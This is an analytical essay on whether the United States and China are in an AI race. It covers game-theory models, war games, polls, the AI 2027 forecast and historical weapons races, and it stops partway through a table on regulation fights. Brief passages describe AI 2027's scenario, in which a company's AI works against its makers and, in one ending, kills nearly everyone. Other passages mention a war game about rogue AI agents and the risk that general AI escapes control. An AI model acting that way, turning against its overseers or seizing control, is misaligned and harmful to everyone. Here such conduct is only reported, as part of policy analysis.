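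*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) questions whether a big enough danger will always restrain a race. In ordinary investment theory, the worse a mistake would be, the stronger the reason to wait. But a state that waits is not protected if its rival goes ahead and causes the disaster anyway. In the two-state game, too, once the rival is racing, the chance of disaster is 20% whatever the other state does, and racing would still be the better choice if that chance were 90%.

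### Spending a lead on safety

The formula s = Δ/e supports the basic idea behind Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead to improve safety. With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.25 gives a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, a lead of 0.4 gives 80%, and a lead of 0.5 or more gives complete safety. But with e at 1, a lead of 0.25 gives only 25%. The more a country fears losing, the less safety it can get from the same lead. This is a problem for the plan because fear of a Chinese victory is the usual reason for wanting the lead.

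The formula also assumes that the lead comes from capability. A state that gets ahead by dropping its precautions can't use that lead to restore them, because it would fall back again as it did so. Better chips, better researchers and tighter protection against theft would all contribute to a lead that could be used for precautions. The model therefore offers more support for export controls and security than for deregulation.

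Δ is the gap between the top two teams, whatever country they are in. The leading American developer's closest rival has usually been another American developer, so it isn't entirely free to use its lead over China to slow down. If it stopped for three months to test a system, an American competitor might overtake it long before a Chinese one did. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* mentions a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed. To use the national lead to slow down, American companies would have to coordinate, either voluntarily or because the government made them.

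The leader also needs to know how large its lead is. Estimates of how far Chinese models trail range from under two months to about eight months, depending on the test. A leader that believed the low estimate when the high one was correct would cut its precautions unnecessarily.

Even a large and well-measured lead might not keep the follower from taking risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can use a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance, doesn't use the risky version unless it catches up. But a very hostile follower that is fairly close behind will use it anyway, and in that case the danger falls if the follower catches up. Most American accounts describe China as a hostile rival not far behind, the situation in which a lead is least reassuring.

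They also found that safety research can backfire. In the two-state game with e at 0.5, suppose racing carries a 26% chance of disaster. Two states that trust each other will hold back, and the chance stays at 10%. If researchers then reduce the risk of racing to 20%, both states race, and the actual chance of disaster doubles. A partial fix therefore may not make the world safer. This is no reason to stop safety research, since further improvements would eventually reduce the danger whatever the states did.

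One good argument for doing safety work late, when a country is already ahead, is set out by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who don't share the view. Safety researchers may learn most by studying very capable systems, and those systems may be able to help with the research. If so, a month of safety work at the end would be more useful than a month now, and slowing down early would waste time. The models above leave this out because they assume that a unit of safety is equally useful whenever a team adds it.

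Aschenbrenner also thinks a treaty would be unstable because either side could too easily break out and race ahead. In the two-state game with e at 0.2, suppose that a state racing alone wins with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8. Its payoff is then 0.792, still less than the 0.81 from mutual restraint, so neither side gains by breaking out. But being the victim of a breakout is now worse, so each state must be 80% confident that the other will hold back, up from 53%, before it is worth holding back itself. In this model, easy breakout makes good inspection far more important, but it doesn't rule out an agreement.

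### What the results rest on

All the numbers in the worked examples are invented, and most of the quantities they stand for have not been measured. Nobody knows the chance that general AI would cause a disaster, how much racing would add to it, or what value of e would describe Xi Jinping or an American president. Opinion polls and war games give some hints about e, but not a numerical value.

Nearly all the results depend on a trade-off between safety and speed, for which there is some evidence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the safety researchers who resigned from leading American companies in 2024, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking priority. But resignations can't show how many months a given precaution adds, and some precautions may save time. Abraham and her co-authors accept that haste could cause small accidents and a public backlash that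 would slow everyone down.

Most of the models also have one winner, who does better than whoever comes second. If a follower can cheaply copy the leader, as Chinese developers have partly done through distillation, coming first is worth less. Abraham and her co-authors say that a large enough second-mover advantage would make the race a different game. They also treat each country as a single player that directs its companies, which doesn't describe either country well.

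Emery-Xu and his co-authors come closest to checking a model against events. They compare their predictions with the missile race, the space race, South Africa's secret nuclear programme, and the countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All four cases fit, but the researchers chose them, and some have other explanations. Countries without nuclear weapons may have held back because their rivals were too far ahead, as the model predicts, or because the treaty offered them civilian technology and they feared punishment. The space race shows that a close rival makes a state hurry, but launching a satellite carried no risk of a shared catastrophe.

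Many of these models give both sides the same payoffs, and dropping that assumption changes how to read the evidence about China. Suppose that in the two-state game e is 0.5 for the United States and 0.2 for China, which Rendall and colleagues think isn't yet bent on a race. The United States races whatever China does. China would prefer mutual restraint, but if the United States races, China does better by racing too, with a payoff of 0.72 instead of 0.672. An observer would see both countries racing and couldn't tell from their conduct that only one had wanted to.

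## War games, opinion polls and forecasts

Game theorists assume that each side works out its best move. Real officials have little time, conflicting advice and rivals they may misunderstand, so researchers also have people act out simulated races and watch what they do.

### Playing the governments

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Over several rounds, the teams decide what research to pay for, what policies to adopt and whether to make agreements, and facilitators work out the consequences. In 2024 the game's organisers reviewed 43 games played over four years. They found that races repeatedly made the simulated world less stable, and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation between rivals. Players negotiated international agreements but had trouble making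 them hold. Cybersecurity often mattered, since a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it, and an unexpected crisis could completely change a game's course.

These findings come from facilitators' experience, which is useful for spotting patterns but a poor basis for estimating how often players race. The game is also a training exercise designed to make players feel the tensions of competition, so some of what the facilitators saw must reflect the game's rules.

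RAND's exercises are shorter and concentrate on Washington. Girven reports that RAND ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine different crises and totalling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players each time. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises about a biological emergency, with 119 participants in total. Groups were of similar size.

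*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the RAND scenario closest to the race argument. Players advise the president, with a facilitator as national security adviser. They first learn from American intelligence that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching general AI within 12 months. That sum is a little under a third of what the four largest American spenders planned to invest in 2026. Then a leading American company claims to have reached general AI already and asks the government for help.

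In six runs of the game, players often wanted more investment and looser energy rules for American developers. Some suggested giving the companies sensitive or even classified data. Predd and colleagues connect players' disagreements about how far to go to what they already believed. Those who thought the first country to reach general AI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a faster, more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

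This suggests that the third link in the race argument, the belief in a lasting advantage, is a large part of what persuades people to race. But RAND did not assign beliefs to players at random, so people who already favoured a hard line towards China may have adopted the belief that justified it. The published takeaways also describe arguments without giving vote counts.

No player represents China in RAND's Two Moonshots. The script has China begin a crash programme, though outsiders have so far seen no sign of one. The exercise can therefore show how some Americans might react to such a programme, but not whether it exists or how China would respond to an American one. Another RAND scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), has players form a simulated committee of the National Security Council and deal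 with an attack by rogue AI agents. Someone who had just spent two hours on that crisis might well rank the dangers differently from someone who had spent two hours on China's moonshot.

Players of Two Moonshots also had to decide whether to believe the technical claims they were given, and wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. This part of the exercise seems realistic. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead.

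*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a July 2026 exercise about a crisis set in 2027. Members of two committees of the House of Representatives played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The agent may be a good guide to how Chinese hackers work, but it has learned much less about when Chinese leaders decide to hold back, because cancelled operations leave no public record.

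CSIS also introduces the exercise by saying that China had "just declared its intentions to dominate the United States in the AI race", referring to Xi's speech in Shanghai that month. Xi did not declare this in the speech, though he may want it. Lawmakers who accept this account will prepare for a crisis by assuming that China has already decided to race.

### A race in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment leaves out most of the politics but allows a fairer comparison, because the researcher can change one rule and keep the rest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. A race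 lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Judging by the number of decisions recorded, the average race had nine or ten rounds.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. A player's risk rose in proportion to their own share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time would face a 30% risk.

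Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be. Unsafe choices were frequent even in the 90% group. A second prediction, that people who generally like taking risks would choose Unsafe more often, also failed.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high as after a rival chose Safe. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then do so about 65% of the time.

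The effect in the title, that falling behind makes people less careful, is weaker. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis ignored players' first choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the results.

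They also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When the maximum risk is 10%, players who always choose Unsafe do best. At 60%, the most successful players start with Unsafe and then respond to what their rival does. At 90%, they start with Safe and then respond to their rival. However, the model fits the experiment best when success has little influence on which strategies spread and players often switch at random. The model gives a possible explanation of the players' behaviour, but the fit is weak evidence for it.

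If governments behave like these players, restraint by one side would encourage restraint by the other, which is how an assurance game can end well. But the players risked only their own winnings, whereas an accident in an AI race between states could also harm a rival who had taken every precaution. The players also did not represent countries or answer to voters or generals, and they could not talk to allies.

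### What Americans and Chinese tell pollsters

Polls can measure how much people would mind a rival winning. In the formal models, this largely determines whether a state races. The answers depend heavily on what respondents are asked to give up.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American technology, surveyed just over 3,000 American adults in spring 2025. About 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred developing it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59% wanted the United States to be ahead and also accepted slower development. A politician could therefore give opposite impressions of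 what the public wants by accurately quoting one result or the other.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, asked 2,000 American adults a different question in autumn 2025. About 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The two polls' sponsors have different aims, so a sponsor's wording alone is unlikely to explain the low support for fast development in both.

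Neither result shows what Americans would choose if slowing down meant that China reached general AI first. They might think their country can keep both its lead and its safety rules, which would be possible if Chinese developers were far enough behind. A poll could test this directly by asking half the respondents to choose between speed and safety, asking the other half the same question with a sentence about China added, and comparing the answers.

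Even when a poll question about slowing AI doesn't mention China, the answer can depend on whether the slowdown would be global. The questionnaire in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asks people how far they agree with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and with the opposite statement, then combines the answers to help correct for people who tend to agree with anything. One government could impose that kind of regulation by itself. The questionnaire also asks about "a global ban" on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. That ban would bind China too, so someone who fears a Chinese lead could consistently support it and oppose the regulation. A pollster who counted both as support for slowing down would miss the difference between slowing down alone and slowing down together with China, on which an agreement between the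 two countries depends.

International surveys allow a comparison of the two publics, though on easier questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries, "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. People who thought AI was very risky or who knew more about it were more in favour. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference.

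Chinese people are also much more optimistic about AI than Americans. In an Ipsos survey reported in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos recruits online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Even so, the two surveys together suggest that many Chinese people who want regulation don't want less AI. They may be worried about fraud, privacy or false information. Their support for regulation doesn't show that they want to slow AI down, nor does their optimism show that they want to beat the Americans.

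For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Ipsos also surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and territories, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about different military uses of AI. Such a survey can help show how much public support governments would have in an arms race, but someone could approve of AI that guides a missile and still want developers to be slow and careful with general AI.

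### Forecasting who gets there first

Forecasters usually predict when general AI will arrive, not who will build it. The survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite is about timing. Someone could expect general AI in 2030 or 2060 and be equally sure either way that an American company will build it. Betting markets take bets on which company will have the top-rated model at the end of a month. They often settle these bets using the Arena ratings, which measure what ordinary users prefer and provide little evidence about research that a company keeps private.

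Two forecasters who agree on how far China lags the United States can still disagree widely about its chance of reaching general AI first, because that chance also depends on how uncertain the lag is. Suppose the best guess is that China would arrive seven months later, the average lag on Epoch's index since 2023, and that errors in this guess follow a bell curve. If the typical error (the standard deviation) is four months, China has roughly a 4% chance of being first. The chance rises to about 16% with a typical error of seven months and 28% with 12 months. Uncertainty about the date of general AI doesn't change these figures if it affects both countries equally. The relevant uncertainty is about events that could affect one country and not the other, such as a discovery in Hangzhou, a blockade of Taiwan or an American pause.

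### AI 2027 as a forecast

The best-known detailed forecast of a race between the United States and China is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025. It tells the story almost month by month, so readers can check it against events. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it predicts a race but does not endorse one.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads throughout. In mid-2026 the Chinese government decides it is falling behind. It merges the work of the country's leading developers under a company called DeepCent and starts moving chips and researchers to a guarded site beside a nuclear power station. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best models are about six months behind. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. That autumn, with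 China about two months behind, a small American committee has to decide how to respond to signs that OpenBrain's newest system is working against its makers. In one ending the committee slows down and keeps control, and in the other it keeps racing and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

The forecast's figures have held up fairly well. Estimates of China's share of computing power run from 5% to 15%, and several tests in 2026 put Chinese models six to eight months behind. But the models were already about that far behind when the forecast was written, so it deserves only modest credit for predicting little change.

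Their forecast of the Chinese government's behaviour has been less accurate. By late November 2026 there was no public sign that Beijing had merged its developers or gathered their chips in one place. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu were still competing for customers and releasing models. The new limits on researchers' travel are a small step towards what was forecast, but nobody has moved those researchers to a guarded site. The merger is the prediction most relevant to whether China is racing, and on the evidence so far it was wrong or at least early.

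In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded their predictions for 2025. They put progress on the quantities they could measure at very roughly 65% of the forecast pace, though most of their other predictions were on schedule. AI 2027 has AI systems matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the forecast pace, that would take about 35 months, until early 2028. When AI 2027 came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028.

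If Chinese leaders never decide to race, the forecast about Beijing will be wrong even if its dates are moved back a year. The merger could still happen if they are only waiting until general AI looks close. American conduct might influence their decision, so an American government that treated *AI 2027* as settled fact and started a crash programme could help make the forecast about China come true.

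## What earlier weapons races show

Governments have run crash programmes against feared rivals before, and historians now know a good deal about what those rivals were doing. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl warn against "mistaken sprints", in which a country rushes to build a weapon because of a wrong belief about a rival. Their two examples are the American race for the atomic bomb and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The hydrogen bomb differs because the Soviet Union really was working on one. With biological weapons, the Soviet Union misjudged the United States.

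### The German bomb

Physicists had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in 1938, Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, and many people thought the Germans might be two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the plutonium research in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had seen no intelligence on the German project, but assumed that German scientists were as clever as his own colleagues and that their government was as interested.

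The German scientists were that clever, but their government was less interested. Belfield and Ruhl write that Hitler decided against a crash programme in the same month. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, and the army needed the workers and materials sooner. Germany kept a small research project, mainly on reactors. The United States began building on an industrial scale, and in 1944 the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of the country's economic output.

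By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wouldn't rely on this. He replied in January 1944 that Germany reportedly had enough uranium and had shown an early interest, and that he couldn't disregard the danger until someone explained both facts away. That November the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers following the Allied armies, concluded from captured papers and laboratories, and from tests of river water, that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in spring 1945, when the Allies held the German scientists. His caution was understandable, but hardly any evidence obtainable without occupying Germany could have satisfied him. Anyone who suspects a hidden Chinese programme for general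 AI could likewise demand proof that is impossible to get.

The work went on, and CERN Courier finds it remarkable how few people at the Los Alamos laboratory questioned it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did, and left in December 1944. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published 40 years later, gives the reasons he heard from colleagues who stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would shorten the war with Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. The project's purpose had also begun to shift. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets.

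Rotblat's departure may have been more complicated than he made it sound. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the British also had reasons to push him out. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship, and Groves worried that foreign scientists would take secrets home.

In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, Rotblat said that once he saw how much money and labour the Americans needed, he doubted that Germany could build an atomic bomb in the middle of a war. This was a sensible way to reason without good intelligence about Germany, but it works less well for AI, because a follower that copies the leader's methods can spend much less.

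Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to start the Manhattan Project in 1942, given what they knew, and that seems fair. By the end of 1944 the original reason, fear of a German bomb, had gone. But the war with Japan was another reason to continue, and by then the project had its own factories, staff and momentum.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. That December, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile effort might be a crash programme. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), describes how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in early 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and how CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

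There were already signs that he was exaggerating. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test flights by July 1959, but by late August it could count only 15. The panel decided that the Soviets were working at a "deliberate" pace. But in February 1960 American analysts still hadn't found any Soviet launch sites, so they based their forecasts on how many missiles one or two factories could make.

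The table compares the forecasts with the true figures. Each agency's figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies' joint range, February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
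| Most agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles than it did, but its leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBM, which was too cumbersome, and wait for a better one. American analysts knew roughly what Soviet factories could produce but didn't know about that decision. An estimate of how many chips China could gather for general AI has the same weakness if nobody knows whether Beijing wants to gather them.

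The correction came in September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union. Analysts now estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, according to the declassified text in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Belfield and Ruhl repeat a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, that the new estimate was exactly four ICBMs, but that figure comes from later analysis. The analysts also estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe. America's allies therefore had reason to fear Soviet missiles, even though the ICBM gap was imaginary.

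John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and his administration learned during its first year that the United States was ahead. The American build-up continued anyway, and by 1967 the country had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Some of this had a separate justification, since missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack better than bombers on runways. But Congress, the Air Force and the manufacturers had all planned for a large force, and it was easier to find a new reason for it than to cancel it.

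### Who gains from a large estimate

The Air Force, which would operate the new ICBMs, gave the highest forecasts of the Soviet force, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), a study of why great powers overreach, the political scientist Jack Snyder offers a general explanation for this sort of pattern. He argues that a few groups gain a lot from military competition, while its costs are spread across everyone else. Those groups often know more about the foreign threat than the public does, so they can exaggerate it with little fear of contradiction. They also trade support with one another, and leaders may come to believe the claims that hold the coalition together. Rendall and colleagues cite Snyder and see a resemblance in technology companies' warnings about China.

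Snyder's account explains the ranking of the forecasts better than their size. Even the Army and Navy forecast more than twice as many Soviet launchers for mid-1963 as there turned out to be, although a low figure would have suited them. Khrushchev's boasts and the lack of photographs misled people regardless of their interests.

People who stand to gain from a threat can still be right about it. Edward Teller had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb since 1942, years before he could cite a Soviet programme as a reason. When he warned in 1949 that Moscow might build one first, he was promoting his own project, but Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb.

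### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, almost four years before American experts expected it. Houghton, a historian of atomic intelligence, notes that they were all the more confused because American intelligence had judged the German project correctly. Belfield and Ruhl add that Soviet spies could not have stolen the design so quickly if the Manhattan Project hadn't produced one. The American race against Germany therefore helped the Soviet Union.

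Teller and his allies now pressed for a hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. That October all eight members present opposed a crash programme, although they thought it had a better than even chance of success within five years. They argued that such a weapon would be useful mainly for killing huge numbers of civilians. They also argued that if the Soviets built one and used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

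Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon outright, partly to set an example. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because instruments outside the Soviet Union would probably detect a test. Governments have no comparable way to detect the training of an AI model.

President Truman rejected the committee's advice in January 1950. By most accounts he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and made up his mind within minutes. His advisers had little direct evidence of a Soviet programme, but the Soviet government had set one up in 1948, partly because the spy Klaus Fuchs had reported on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. The American effort was small at the time. Within a month of Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered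 faster work. The United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on either way. Sakharov was a young physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions, but few witnesses were better placed to judge. The committee was therefore probably wrong to hope that an American example would restrain Moscow.

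Its claim that the United States could safely hold back has stood up better. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in the 1970s that the country could have waited for clear signs of a Soviet hydrogen bomb and still caught up before the Soviets had a useful number of them. Nobody can test this, but the United States did have a large lead in atomic bombs to fall back on. A state that waited to build general AI would have a comparable safeguard only if its nuclear deterrent still worked.

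The Soviet Union became a real rival in missiles too, but later than Americans had feared. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), analysts saw no evidence that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers, but thought them "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority". By about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, cites work from the 1970s by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who denied that the United States had instigated the race and showed that American forecasts in the 1960s were usually too low. Anyone who discounted every warning after the missile gap would have been wrong for most of the following decade. But Moscow might have built fewer missiles if it had not faced 1,000 Minutemen.

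### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, partly because nuclear weapons seemed to make it unnecessary. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that was disguised as a civilian drug industry. Including its military laboratories, the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

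Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote after emigrating to the United States that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. The Americans weren't, but their counter-intelligence may have encouraged the belief. Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian and former diplomat, wrote in 2000 that it had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. Other motives mattered. Leading Soviet biologists wanted money for genetic engineering, and generals saw the value of a weapon the other side had given up.

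Alibek visited several former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no programme. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report claiming there was one. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the Soviet programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, but American officials still accuse Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

Of these four cases, this one most supports people who distrust an agreement with Beijing. The United States ended its biological weapons programme first and then kept to the treaty, while its rival continued its own and broke the treaty. But American restraint appears to have done the country little harm, because it never relied on these weapons to deter an attack.

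### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In all these cases governments paid for the weapons and decided whether to build them. Truman could have ended work on the hydrogen bomb with an order. But private companies build today's frontier AI models. If Washington learned that Beijing had no interest in general AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete with each other. Correcting a mistaken belief about China might therefore slow American AI less than correcting the mistaken belief about Germany's bomb programme could have slowed the Manhattan Project.

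Unlike an ICBM, a frontier model can also earn money by writing software and answering customers' questions. Restraint therefore costs more, and a large AI project is much weaker evidence of hostile aims than a missile base. Biological weapons are the closest match to AI, because factories that make vaccines can also grow germs for war. Western governments suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

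AI research is far more open than any of these programmes were, so a rival has less need for spies like Klaus Fuchs. When outsiders can test a model, it is hard to imagine an error as large as the one in 1960, when analysts forecast at least 35 times too many launchers. Mistakes about unreleased systems and intentions are still quite possible. Belfield and Ruhl also cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily, leading others to pursue abilities that nobody has.

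The biggest difference is that general AI might itself escape control, the danger that Rendall and colleagues consider new to this race. Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but they calculated that it wouldn't. Nobody knows how to do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

The nearest precedent among these cases again involves biological weapons. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person and has no aims, so the outbreak ended within weeks. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and later built a larger anthrax plant in Kazakhstan.

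## How fear of China has affected American developers and policy

The missile gap affected what the United States built even though most of the Soviet missiles didn't exist. Fear of a Chinese lead in AI could likewise affect American conduct whether or not Beijing is racing. It could do so in four ways:

- Developers and officials might sincerely come to believe that they ought to hurry.
- Companies might use China as an argument against regulation.
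- Companies might use it to obtain public money, contracts and permits.
- A pause by one company, or one country, might come to look pointless.

These effects are hard to measure because people also cite China to support things they already wanted. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, as saying R1 showed that Trump had been right. R1 made the decision easier to defend, but it can't have caused it, because the Republican Party had already promised to repeal the order in its July 2024 platform.

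A speech that mentions China is therefore weak evidence. Better evidence comes from decisions that made someone lose money or influence, and from decisions whose makers wrote down their reasons.

### Sincere belief

Amodei's fear of China seems sincere. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly and keep the best chips from its rivals. Under this plan, authoritarian countries could share the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and would otherwise face a much stronger military. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese owners. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a large loss to accept if the fear were only rhetoric. But Anthropic also gains commercially from the chip controls Amodei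 supports, because they hold back cheaper Chinese competitors.

According to Transformer, many of Biden's officials came to believe after ChatGPT appeared that general AI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate. Think tanks with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds Transformer, seem to have influenced them. The administration issued the first broad export controls on AI chips a month before ChatGPT's release, so these ideas explain only part of that policy. They probably explain more of its later tightening, which American chip companies opposed because it cost them sales.

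The Trump administration often talks about a race with China, but usually means a race to spread AI, which has no set end, rather than a race to reach general AI first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent general AI "a distraction". David Sacks said that winning meant a world that runs on American technology rather than Chinese. Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China makes much more sense if he wants Chinese developers to depend on American chips, as Sacks does, than if he thinks the first country to reach general AI will rule the other.

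People who say they fear China recommend opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, while Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each recommendation suits the company's business. This doesn't prove that either company is insincere, but it suggests that fear of China is a weaker guide to policy than either side implies.

### An argument against rules

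Technology companies were citing Chinese competition to argue against regulation before general AI was a common topic in Washington. In 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica user-data scandal. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

OpenAI used the argument much more heavily in March 2025, when it sent the White House its suggestions for an AI plan. It warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that every policy proposal referred to it. OpenAI cited the rivalry as a reason to build data centres faster, have government agencies use more AI, and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Google's submission the same month also described a global competition that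 policy would decide.

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It opens by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and it recommends cutting regulations, speeding up permits for data centres, discouraging state AI laws and expanding the military's use of AI. It also recommends research on controlling AI systems and tests of frontier models for national security risks, although nearly all the pressure on companies was to move faster.

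The table shows how some of the main fights over regulation ended.

| Date | What people wanted when they cited China | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models | The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it |
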